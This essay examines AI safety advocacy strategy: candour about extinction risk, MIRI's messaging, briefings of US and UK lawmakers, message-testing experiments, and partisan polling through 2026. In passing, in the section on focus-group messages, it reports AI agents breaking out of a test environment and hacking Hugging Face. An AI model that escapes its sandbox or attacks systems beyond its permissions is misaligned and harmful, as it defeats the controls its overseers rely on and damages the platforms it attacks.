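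Leahy and Gabe admitted that people who spoke up would suffer "a personal hit in the short term", so they agreed with the advisers that candour hurts someone who tries it alone. They disagreed about what happens when many people try it. An official may dismiss a single adviser who talks about extinction as a crank, but would find that harder if, as the commenter on the essay suggested, 50 people from well-known institutions and AI companies gave the same warning. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 had already made the warning more respectable in this way, but it didn't call for the halt that Leahy and Gabe wanted people to endorse.

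### Second-best policies and honesty

The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, used the minimum wage as an analogy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and they are being honest as long as they don't misrepresent their preference. Similarly, someone could think a perfect society would pause AI development and still recommend responsible scaling policies in the real one.

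Leahy and Gabe had called Paul Christiano's silence the "loudest". Christiano, a researcher who founded METR's parent organisation, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that the risk from rapid AI development was very large and that a durable, enforced global pause would reduce it further than even very good scaling policies. He favoured the policies because he expected a pause to be very costly and hard to achieve. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was also promoting scaling policies, and several people had asked him to say whether he wanted a pause. He replied by setting out his views in *We're Not Ready*, where he also disclosed his family's financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

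The analogy less clearly excuses an adviser whose listeners never learn about the $20. Habryka gave the example of Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters mentioned catastrophic projections about AGI and asked how great the risk was. Matheny answered, "I don't know. I think it's a really difficult question," then recommended third-party tests and audits. Habryka thought this misrepresented what Matheny believed. Another commenter was disappointed by the answer but thought calling it a lie was "a bit of a stretch". Matheny may have been uncertain, as many experts were. But if he was more worried than he sounded, Peters lost the chance to learn that from someone he had reason to trust.

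Other commenters thought the essay's definition of lying was too broad. One pointed out that he takes iron supplements once a week without telling people, so they presumably believe he doesn't, yet nobody would call him a liar. The policy staff's critic thought an adviser could keep quiet about takeover if nobody asked, but would be lying if he understated the risk in answer to a direct question.

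Some of the people accused in the essay may not have held the belief attributed to them. One commenter thought that well-designed scaling policies, if enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5 percent and were close to the best policy available. Another argued that scientists had helped the climate cause by saying publicly that the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse "degrowth", a deliberate shrinking of the economy, had hurt it. He wanted people to be open about the risk of catastrophe without having to support a pause, which he thought was bad policy.

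An adviser may be entitled to say nothing about extinction and still be making a mistake, so none of this settles whether keeping quiet works. Leahy and Gabe held that people should be honest even if they expect honesty to make disaster more likely, so evidence about officials' reactions is relevant to their strategic claim but not their moral one.

Habryka also made a strategic case for speaking publicly about existential risk. In the five years or so before 2023, he said, people working on AI governance had usually been the loudest in asking others not to do so and to stay out of the media, in case they looked like clowns. Others then ignored this advice and published open letters and articles. He believed these had moved policy, but admitted that the arrival of ChatGPT could explain the change equally well. The former Conjecture employee doubted that anyone could have spoken so openly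 before ChatGPT without facing the ridicule that people feared.

Habryka and the former employee both thought that silence also damages credibility. Habryka had heard that people in Washington recruited colleagues from effective altruism and asked them to play down the connection. He expected a fierce reaction when the public found out, and thought trust would be very hard to rebuild. The former employee was glad that Politico had reported on Open Philanthropy's network, tentatively wished the people involved had disclosed it first, and thought the exposure had so far hindered their work very little.

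The former employee also worried about tone. An adviser who says that AI has "immense potential, but also immense risks" is telling the truth, but doesn't sound like someone who thinks everyone might die. Officials may then mention catastrophic risk in a press release without believing that it requires drastic action. But the former employee had found that the full argument took a long time to explain and a grave tone sometimes got people dismissed as ridiculous.

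### MIRI's refusal to soften its message

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejected the credibility argument more openly than any other organisation. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that spent most of its history on technical research and is best known for its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In May 2024 it published a communications strategy that aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Its more modest request was that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", the agreements and controls over computing hardware they would need if they later decided to stop.

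MIRI's communications manager wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay well within the Overton window, and hoard "status and credibility points" without spending any "on being weird". She gave three reasons for refusing. Many organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, so MIRI could fill a gap by being candid. Audiences were tired of ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Probably most important, MIRI was asking for such drastic measures that it thought only the full message could motivate anyone to take them.

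She accepted that officials might discount MIRI's views or stop inviting it for a while. She wanted to protect MIRI's reputation for saying what it meant, which she expected to last longer than its access to officials.

Her third reason explains much of the disagreement with the pragmatists. Two people could agree exactly on how officials react to talk of extinction and still give opposite advice, depending on how much they think safety audits would help. Suppose mentioning extinction would reduce an adviser's chance of getting an office to support audits from 30 percent to 20 percent. If audits would prevent most of the danger, that is a large loss. If they would hardly help, as MIRI believed of any compromise short of a shutdown, the adviser loses very little, and even a small chance of winning support for a shutdown is worth more.

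MIRI wanted to reach the general public as well as policymakers, since elected officials want to please their constituents. It planned to do so through interviews, opinion pieces, a new website and a short book, which came out in 2025. But it decided against "grass-roots advocacy, protests, demonstrations, and so on", because it thought this work didn't suit its strengths and was encouraged by others' progress. Some of its staff joined protests as individuals. MIRI is an exception to the idea that groups avoided organising the public because they feared sounding extreme, since it had no such fear.

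A group that talks bluntly about extinction can still care about its credibility. Mitch, a former English teacher who had joined MIRI's communications team, wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not." He explained that the staff spoke up even when it made them look less respectable, but checked their claims so carefully that they published less than they wanted.

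A reader replied that MIRI was damaging its credibility by overstating its certainty. The reader thought that saying "if we build it we all die" invites critics to mock the speaker for claiming to know too much. The reader suggested that MIRI instead report that some experts put the chance of disaster near 99 percent and others near 1 percent, which the reader considered alarming enough. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that MIRI presents its own opinion and has never claimed to speak for a consensus. The reader was willing to talk about extinction and objected only to the confidence with which MIRI predicted it. Officials might well have the same reaction, but advisers who avoided the subject altogether could not learn whether they did.

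### Congressional staffers in 2023

The best-documented early attempt to find out how officials react took place in May and June 2023. Orpheus, an adviser working on policy projects at the Center for AI Safety, had asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance about approaching Congress, and found that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. He then went to Washington and held 50 to 70 meetings with staffers, which he describes in detail in an interview with hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

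Most staffers Orpheus spoke to had no firm opinion about extinction, though he had half expected them to treat it as science fiction. Some told him they were already worried. They were grateful to have someone explain what a language model was or how many companies were building the most advanced systems. But few planned to do anything about extinction. A typical staffer was glad somebody else was thinking about it and didn't expect their member of Congress to take it up.

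In about a tenth of the offices, the member was very interested in AI and was considering writing or contributing to a bill. Some staffers sent Orpheus drafts of their work, and he met two members of Congress through their staff. He counted about four staffers, or 6 to 8 percent of his meetings, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help with legislation. He thought most of the trip's value probably came from finding them.

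Orpheus met staffers who had answered a mass email about AI, at a time when interest in AI was high in Washington. Those who thought the Center for AI Safety was ridiculous could ignore the email. He noted that staffers are supposed to be kind and won't tell a visitor he has wasted their time, so he gave more weight to introductions and follow-up questions. Only a minority of the staffers offered these, and his account is the only source for them.

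He had also softened his message, unlike the staff of the Center for AI Policy. He told staffers that he worked on "global security risks" from advanced AI. He mentioned loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, as one item in a longer list and rarely as his main point. He said he would probably stress it more if he did it again. His meetings are therefore decent evidence that a staffer would listen to someone from an organisation known for warning about extinction, but weaker evidence of how the same staffer would have reacted to half an hour on AI takeover.

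Colleagues had discouraged him from being direct. One fairly prominent person in AI governance told him not to approach Congress at all. He found that the culture among safety advocates in Washington rewarded people for saying what an audience would receive well and penalized them for saying what they really thought. He accepted part of the reasoning, believing that some people there would lose "seriousness points" if they were fully direct. But the strength of the pressure surprised him, and he thought it had slowed new policy work considerably.

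In a later review of the conversation, Orpheus wrote that officials no longer needed to hear that AI mattered to national security. He advised people to explain specific dangers clearly, especially AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and to bring draft legislation.

Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said in September 2023 that he was "concerned about those existential things", according to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. He felt more urgency about AI already in use, such as software that selects job applicants. He didn't mock concern about extinction, but an adviser who wanted his help with it would have had to persuade him to give it higher priority. This kind of indifference may have been a bigger obstacle than ridicule in 2023.

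### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a British campaign group, later tested a much blunter message. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser García Martínez, describes briefings that she and her colleagues gave to more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Slightly over a third were in the House of Commons, a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

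ControlAI asked each lawmaker it met to support a public statement that AI poses an extinction risk and that the most advanced systems need regulation. One in three did, about two dozen in all, although people had told the group at the start that no lawmaker would ever support such strong wording.

García Martínez agreed with the cautious advisers that her own credibility was limited. If she told a lawmaker that AI could cause extinction, she would have to prove it, and she didn't think a campaign group's policy adviser had the standing to do so. So she relied mostly on the credibility of the people who had signed the 2023 statement. She showed lawmakers the statement and its list of signatories, and explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were. Some lawmakers were startled to see the heads of AI companies on the list. Others suspected the companies of exaggerating to attract investors.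 She replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares.

She still met plenty of doubt. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, because "that is what boards are for!" She estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI.

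These results have some of the same weaknesses as Orpheus's. García Martínez first approached parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, and later wrote to others without an introduction. The one-in-three figure covers only those who agreed to a meeting, so the share among all British lawmakers would surely have been lower. Politeness is less of a problem, because a lawmaker can be polite without signing. ControlAI reported its own success, but its supporters declared their support publicly, so outsiders could check who they were.

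The gap between signing the campaign's statement and acting on it is wider. García Martínez told readers who asked about ControlAI's proposals that it wanted a regulator with power to license the training of large AI models and to ban the development of superintelligence. A lawmaker could support the statement without supporting all of this or spending any time on a bill, and members of the devolved legislatures wouldn't vote on a UK-wide law. García Martínez acknowledged that the Labour government was focused on economic growth and public services, although its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic".

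ControlAI did disprove the prediction that no lawmaker would sign. The effect on its standing with the two-thirds who didn't sign is unknown. If some of them privately decided that ControlAI was a group of cranks, it would have had trouble detecting this, and the damage would have appeared only when it or another safety group came back with a smaller request. ControlAI began the briefings only in late 2024 and published its results in May 2025, so the groups that kept quiet in 2024 couldn't have learned from them. But those groups could have tried something similar, since the statement that García Martínez relied on had been available since May 2023.

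### Experiments on extinction messages

Researchers have tested extinction messages more carefully on the public than on officials. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x risk* reports an experiment on 1,200 Americans that she ran during her master's degree at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to read nothing or one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk: one frightening, one hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one that moved from fear to hope.

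The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9 percent gave existential risk the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 2 percent of people who had read no article. But its readers also found it less credible than the hopeful article, as the cautious advisers would have predicted, and the lower credibility partly offset the effect of the fear.

The advisers also predicted that a loss of credibility would reduce support for modest proposals. Johanna asked people whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of all three articles, including the least credible one, supported this more than people who had read nothing. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were too small to rule out chance. The frightening article increased support for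 a six-month pause the most. Johanna cautioned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader of her results added that something other than tone could have caused the differences, because she had used only one article for each tone.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments. The three studies ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten these in the style of the *New York Times*.

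People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Each increase is about 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

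Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, as critics of the safety groups often say. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result fell just short of significance after correction and didn't recur in the third study. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to warn about both extinction and bias, but trust in the person giving the warning was not among the 19 outcomes the researchers measured.

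A message may change people's beliefs without being the best way to get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last, though existential risk ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

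Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people become defensive when reminded of death, and have trouble relating to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. But participants had to choose between messages, so the scores are relative, and a message that comes last can still persuade people. The survey also had no comparison group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether the extinction messages put anyone off. Its results are compatible with the small increases in concern that Hoes and Gilardi found.

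Campaigners may be able to talk about both present harms and future catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the message that worked with all the groups began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children. It then described OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment and hacking the AI platform Hugging Face, before turning to future catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack happened in 2026, so campaigners in 2024 could not have used that part of the message.

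People who choose to hear the full argument about extinction risk can change their minds a good deal in one evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion about MIRI's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The attendees were already far more worried than the general public, and there was no control group.

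Voters' reactions are a poor guide to officials' reactions. A participant in an experiment reads an article by a stranger and answers questions about it, whereas an official may meet the same adviser for years, hears from industry lobbyists who call the adviser an alarmist, and has to defend any bill to colleagues who might laugh at it. She could also respond to an extinction warning she found silly if enough of her voters were frightened, so a public campaign might succeed with a message that would fail in a private meeting with her.

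The closest thing to a large survey of officials is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which covers 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, when extinction warnings were most prominent. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. The survey didn't test extinction messages, and the release of ChatGPT between the two rounds could account for the whole increase, but the warnings hadn't turned local officials against regulation. In the same survey, 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so many would need a trusted adviser if they had to make one.

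## The fear of making AI safety partisan, 2024

In 2024, officials who took warnings about AI seriously still needed votes from both parties to pass a bill. Some people in and around the safety groups feared that a public campaign would make one party's votes impossible to win. They worried that if Democrats adopted AI safety as their cause, Republicans would turn against it and oppose every later proposal before reading it.

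Most written statements of this fear come from people around the groups. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) pointed to climate change and Covid as problems where politicisation had weakened society's response. They were writing about a feud between researchers who study present harms such as bias and researchers who fear losing control of AI. They argued that when people sort into two hostile camps, each camp has fewer members who can explain its views to the other. A later writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who claimed no expertise in politicisation, had the same worry about political parties. Neither party had yet taken a clear position on AI safety, and the writer saw little hope of averting disaster in the long term if one came to oppose it completely.

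### How an issue becomes partisan

The forum writer relied on a theory from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. In this theory, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups usually handles an issue, discussing it in technical terms and changing policy a little at a time. Baumgartner and Jones call this a closed policy subsystem. Occasionally party leaders start to argue about the issue, and policy can then change suddenly and for ideological reasons. A social movement, a disaster, or reporters who retell the issue as a moral story can set this off.

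A president's support for a bill can divide Congress by party. The political scientist Frances Lee, whom Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias quote in a 2021 essay for the newsletter Slow Boring, attributed this to the president's role as the most visible leader of a party. When a president champions a bill and it passes, members of the president's party share the credit. Members of the other party get little of it and may do worse at the next election, so they have a reason to vote against the bill even if they like what is in it.

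Voters then tend to follow their leaders. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* attributes the partisan gap on vaccines mainly to years of messages from prominent Democrats and Republicans. In its experiment, correcting misinformation made people see vaccines as less harmful only when the correction came from someone in their own party. Once voters have taken sides, a legislator who compromises can expect a challenger in the next primary.

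A bill can fail if it loses one party's support, even if the other party unites behind it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democratic caucus had 51 members in 2024. Suppose 70 percent of senators in each party support safety audits, so a bill requiring them would get about 70 votes. If Democrats then make audits their cause, and all 51 back the bill while nine in ten Republicans oppose it, it fails with about 56 votes.

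In their 2021 essay on "Secret Congress", Bazelon and Yglesias argued that the public's inattention makes bipartisan laws possible. Leicht later doubted that this would work for AI safety rules. Late in Trump's first term, Congress passed a bill that approved $35 billion for clean energy research and cut the use of a potent group of greenhouse gases, and few people thought of it as a climate bill. Bills on immigration and on background checks for gun buyers were constantly in the news, and they failed. Bazelon and Yglesias advised advocates to educate staffers and give interested members the kind of free labour that Hall and Deardorff described, and advised against "launching a hashtag campaign" or building a mass membership group. Most AI safety groups worked more or less this way in 2024.

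But the theory has plenty of exceptions. A politics blog at Claremont McKenna College quotes the journalist David Leonhardt's list of bipartisan laws under Biden, which includes laws on infrastructure, same-sex marriage and gun violence, none of them obscure. Brookings' *The limits of legislative transparency* defends private negotiation, which can protect legislators from their voters while they work out a deal, but warns that secrecy alone doesn't produce compromise.

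It was also hard to keep a bill secret. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. A bill takes months to get through committees and both chambers, and he was sure that at least one of those lobbyists would notice. He argued that opposition would appear whenever advocates introduced a bill, and that they only seem to cause it because of the timing.

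### Gun control, climate change and the ozone layer

Gun control was the forum writer's main example of what could happen to AI safety. Before the 1980s, officials and experts mostly discussed it as a way to prevent crime. In 1977, dissident members of the National Rifle Association (NRA) took control at its convention in Cincinnati and turned it from an organisation concerned with hunting, marksmanship and conservation into a defender of the right to bear arms. Gun control became a question of party and identity. Some states let people carry guns without a permit, while others passed "red-flag" laws, which let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous.

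But this history doesn't show that gun-control groups divided the parties by campaigning. Opponents of regulation ran the campaign that mattered. Congress had passed the Gun Control Act nine years before the Cincinnati convention, after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, and NRA members would have resented that law even if supporters of gun control had said less in public. The parties were also growing apart on many other subjects, so some of the division might have happened without the NRA. The example is better evidence that regulation provokes the people it restricts, which can happen even when its supporters work quietly.

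Division did not end all lawmaking on guns either. The writer noted that both parties' supporters widely favour keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. The law on Leonhardt's list passed in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, while the shooting still had national attention. AI safety advocates could presumably get modest laws passed in the same way. The writer observed that this is less comforting to people who think surviving advanced AI will require many strict laws.

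In 2026, *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on an online forum, made a similar comparison with climate change. Climate campaigners appealed to values that nearly everyone shares, such as protecting children's future, but the issue still divided the parties. According to the essay, industries that stood to lose money spent decades portraying climate change as a left-wing hobby, and the proposed solutions, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled what the left already wanted. AI companies have just as much reason to oppose strict rules, and AI safety groups propose similar solutions.

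Publicity alone need not make an issue partisan. Damage to the ozone layer, an example the forum writer also mentions, was front-page news in the 1980s, yet the Senate approved the treaty to protect it by 83 votes to 0. The writer credits clear evidence of the damage and an industry that helped to work out a solution. AI safety groups in 2024 had neither advantage, since experts disagreed about the danger and much of the industry was lobbying against them.

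### Why 2024 seemed a bad time

President Biden had signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, so AI policy was already associated with one party's leader when the election year began. In July 2024 the Republicans promised in their platform to repeal the order, saying it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. That month, *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reported that some prominent AI investors were backing Trump, partly because they found the Biden administration too cautious. A group that campaigned to defend the order's safety rules would have seemed to be campaigning for Biden.

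The groups were also easy to portray as Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz, who funded much of the field, had been a major donor to Democratic campaigns since 2016. Many safety researchers live around Berkeley, where, according to Green-Lowe, 90 percent of voters chose Kamala Harris in 2024. Politico's article on Open Philanthropy had already shown that Republicans could discover these ties without a public campaign.

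Still, the parties had not taken opposing sides on AI safety. Democrats were divided over California's SB 1047, and Trump called AI "scary" and "dangerous" that year. This gave cautious groups a reason to avoid pushing either party into a firm position, but it also gave bolder groups a chance to recruit Republicans who were still undecided.

### Green-Lowe's precautions

Green-Lowe took the second view. In May 2025 he called partisan polarization "a real concern", especially for people who don't realise how much their vocabulary differs from the average American's, but he thought groups could manage it with ordinary care. In his experience, about four hours of training per person was enough. He wrote that well-meaning people can easily learn to stop comparing AI to climate change or Covid during working hours, and that anyone too partisan to do so should stay out of public advocacy.

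He also advised groups to insist that any bill they endorse has sponsors from both parties, and to check that the open letters they sign insult neither. They should keep track of their staff's politics and recruit from whichever party is underrepresented on staff. A group with a few Republicans in the office can ask them whether a draft sounds neutral. He recommended connecting AI bills to causes that particular senators already cared about. Among Republicans, for example, Chuck Grassley has long championed whistleblowers, and Josh Hawley distrusts large technology companies.

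This is sensible advice for meetings on Capitol Hill, though Green-Lowe's only evidence that it works was his own experience. It can't stop a president from adopting a group's proposal or an opponent from calling the proposal partisan. Requiring sponsors from both parties also lets either party block the group's plans by refusing to sign. Green-Lowe accepted that drawback. He wanted advocates to press legislators hard but respect a refusal, because he expected any attempt to get around them to backfire. This approach means waiting for Congress, which is hard to accept for people who think superintelligence may arrive within a few years.

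### Did quiet work with Biden make the subject partisan?

One of Green-Lowe's readers thought AI safety had already become partisan, and not because of careless language. Advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and it adopted some of them. According to this reader, "that alone was enough to create lasting Republican opposition" to what had been a fairly neutral issue. If the reader was right, insider work had caused the problem that groups hoped to avoid by not campaigning.

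A second reader doubted that the opposition would last. The reader thought Republicans opposed whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly, and that some in Congress were backing protection for AI whistleblowers that same week. Green-Lowe mostly agreed. Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk, but were waiting for the Trump administration to announce its position. He attributed their party's opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done.

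He was harsher about the advocates who had worked on the order. He wrote that an executive order is by definition not bipartisan, and that supporting one that only one party wanted was "careless". The order required companies to report the results of safety tests but didn't stop them from releasing a model that had done badly. It would have needed further laws to be effective, and it had made those laws harder to pass. He couldn't see what the advocates' overall plan had been.

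A reader defended supporters of the executive order, arguing that many people had expected Congress to do nothing for years, so executive action was attractive to anyone who thought time was short. The reader added that the order had drawn attention to safety testing, brought rules on training AI models into the Overton window, and given companies a reason to fix problems they would otherwise have to report. The reader conceded that Green-Lowe might still be right about the order. Green-Lowe chose not to argue the point further. He said his main claim was that working with both parties does no harm, so fear of a backlash can't justify avoiding advocacy altogether.

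Lee's research supports the first reader, since she found that members of the other party have a political reason to resist whatever a president champions. But nobody can know how Republicans would have treated AI safety without Biden's order, and many of them would have disliked new rules for business anyway. Later events suggest that their opposition was weak. Trump repealed Biden's order on returning to office, but on 2 June 2026 he signed his own, which, according to the Star-Telegram, asks developers to voluntarily submit their models for a government security review. His order is less demanding than Biden's, but a party permanently opposed to the idea wouldn't have produced it.

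### What Democratic and Republican voters thought

Republican and Democratic voters became more alike in their worry about AI between 2023 and 2025. If AI safety had become partisan among voters, they should have moved apart. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2023 Republicans were the more worried party by 13 points. By June 2025 half of each party was more concerned than excited, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

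Questions about government produce larger gaps. Public Citizen lists a September 2024 YouGov poll on whether people wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether about 1,300 adults, most of them asked twice, thought the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

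| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| September 2024 | Want more regulation of the AI industry | 83% (Harris supporters) | 66% (Trump supporters) | Public Citizen |
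| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| 2024 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | Pew Research Center |
| February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | Pew Research Center |

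The gap of 22 to 24 points in the Annenberg polls is large, but the two sides are not calling for opposite things. In summer 2026 only 9 percent of Republicans thought the government had regulated AI too much, about the same share as among Democrats. Most of the other Republicans who didn't answer "too little" thought the amount was about right, and some of them were probably expressing approval of Trump, since their party was in power. In 2024 Trump's supporters were more eager to regulate AI than any of the other 39 industries YouGov asked about.

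The figures on confidence depend on who is president. Between 2024 and 2026 the parties swapped places, as they would if people were judging the administration rather than AI policy. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which polls Americans daily, recorded a similar switch. From December 2024, the month after Trump's victory, Republicans supported AI development more than Democrats did. *Support for AI Development* suggests that people are more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in charge. This is a mild form of the pattern of voters following their leaders, and a presidential election triggered it without any campaign on AI safety.

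Pollsters can make the partisan gap on AI regulation look larger or smaller by changing the question. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, calls partisan differences "negligible". Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports the institute's finding that 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans said the industry needs regulatory guardrails. But when the institute asked about a "formal review process" for AI models in June 2026, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans were in favour. That 12-point gap is too large to call "negligible", though majorities of both parties supported the review.

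International agreements divide voters more sharply by party. In a Fox News (2026) poll that May, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Groups such as MIRI, which want a worldwide halt, would therefore have more trouble winning Republican support than groups that want domestic safety audits.

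Data centres offer a rough test of how loud public campaigns affect partisanship. By 2026, plans to build them had set off local protests across the country. Between the two Annenberg polls, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. The gap between the parties narrowed slightly as the issue became more contentious. Local concerns such as power bills are different from the risk of human extinction, but people who feared that a campaign would make AI safety partisan would have expected the gap to widen.

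### What might happen if party leaders took sides

These polls can't show how voters would react if party leaders took firm, opposing positions on AI, because the leaders had not done so. Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes Republicans as divided. The White House told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, resisted Trump's attempts to override state AI laws. Dean Ball, who had been the lead author of the Trump administration's AI plan, said that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

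Some surveys have tested how well support for regulation holds up when people hear arguments against it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave people background information and the case for and against each policy before asking their opinion. In its report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress, although they found the opposing argument about innovation persuasive. But they heard that argument from a pollster, and might respond differently if it came from Trump.

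In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters statements by well-known people without saying who had made them. Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man", and 35 percent agreed with a statement by David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, in favour of cutting red tape. A follow-up experiment could name the speakers for half the participants to see whether Republicans moved towards Sacks and Democrats away from Hawley.

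No such experiment on AI safety rules seems to have appeared. The nearest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which tested whether people excuse their own party by telling some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. It also asked about AI regulation. In one group of 1,477 participants, who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats, 41 percent agreed with immediately pausing the development and use of powerful AI systems. That is surprisingly high for a proposal that most safety groups considered too extreme to mention.

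Research on other subjects suggests that party leaders could move these numbers a good deal, within limits. In three experiments, Robison (*Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*) found that a party's endorsement had much less effect on its supporters when they learned that lobbyists or donors had influenced it. AI companies spend heavily on lobbying, so a party that sided with them might have trouble persuading its voters. The finding would also apply to a party that adopted proposals from groups funded by a billionaire.

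Voters may also be easier to divide over AI's effects on the economy than over its safety. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* that found beliefs about those effects already follow political lines in North America. The study's findings imply that politicians could easily exploit this divide. A safety group that campaigned on jobs because the message tested well might be choosing the subject on which the parties were most ready to disagree.

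### The left, the right and AI safety by 2026

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* claimed that AI safety was "starting to be seen as kind of left-coded", and blamed advocates' habits as well as their policies. It argued that prominent safety advocates were making people doubt how worried they really were about AI by sharing their opinions on housing, foreign policy and campus culture, and were driving away people who disagreed with those opinions. It compared them to an astronomer who announces that an asteroid may hit the Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. The paper recommended that safety organisations take no position on any other issue and look for champions in both parties.

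The essay offered no survey showing that the public saw AI safety as left-wing. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 23 percent of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI and 25 percent trusted Republicans more, while a majority trusted neither or didn't know. Officials and activists, who follow these quarrels more closely than voters do, may still have seen AI safety as left-wing.

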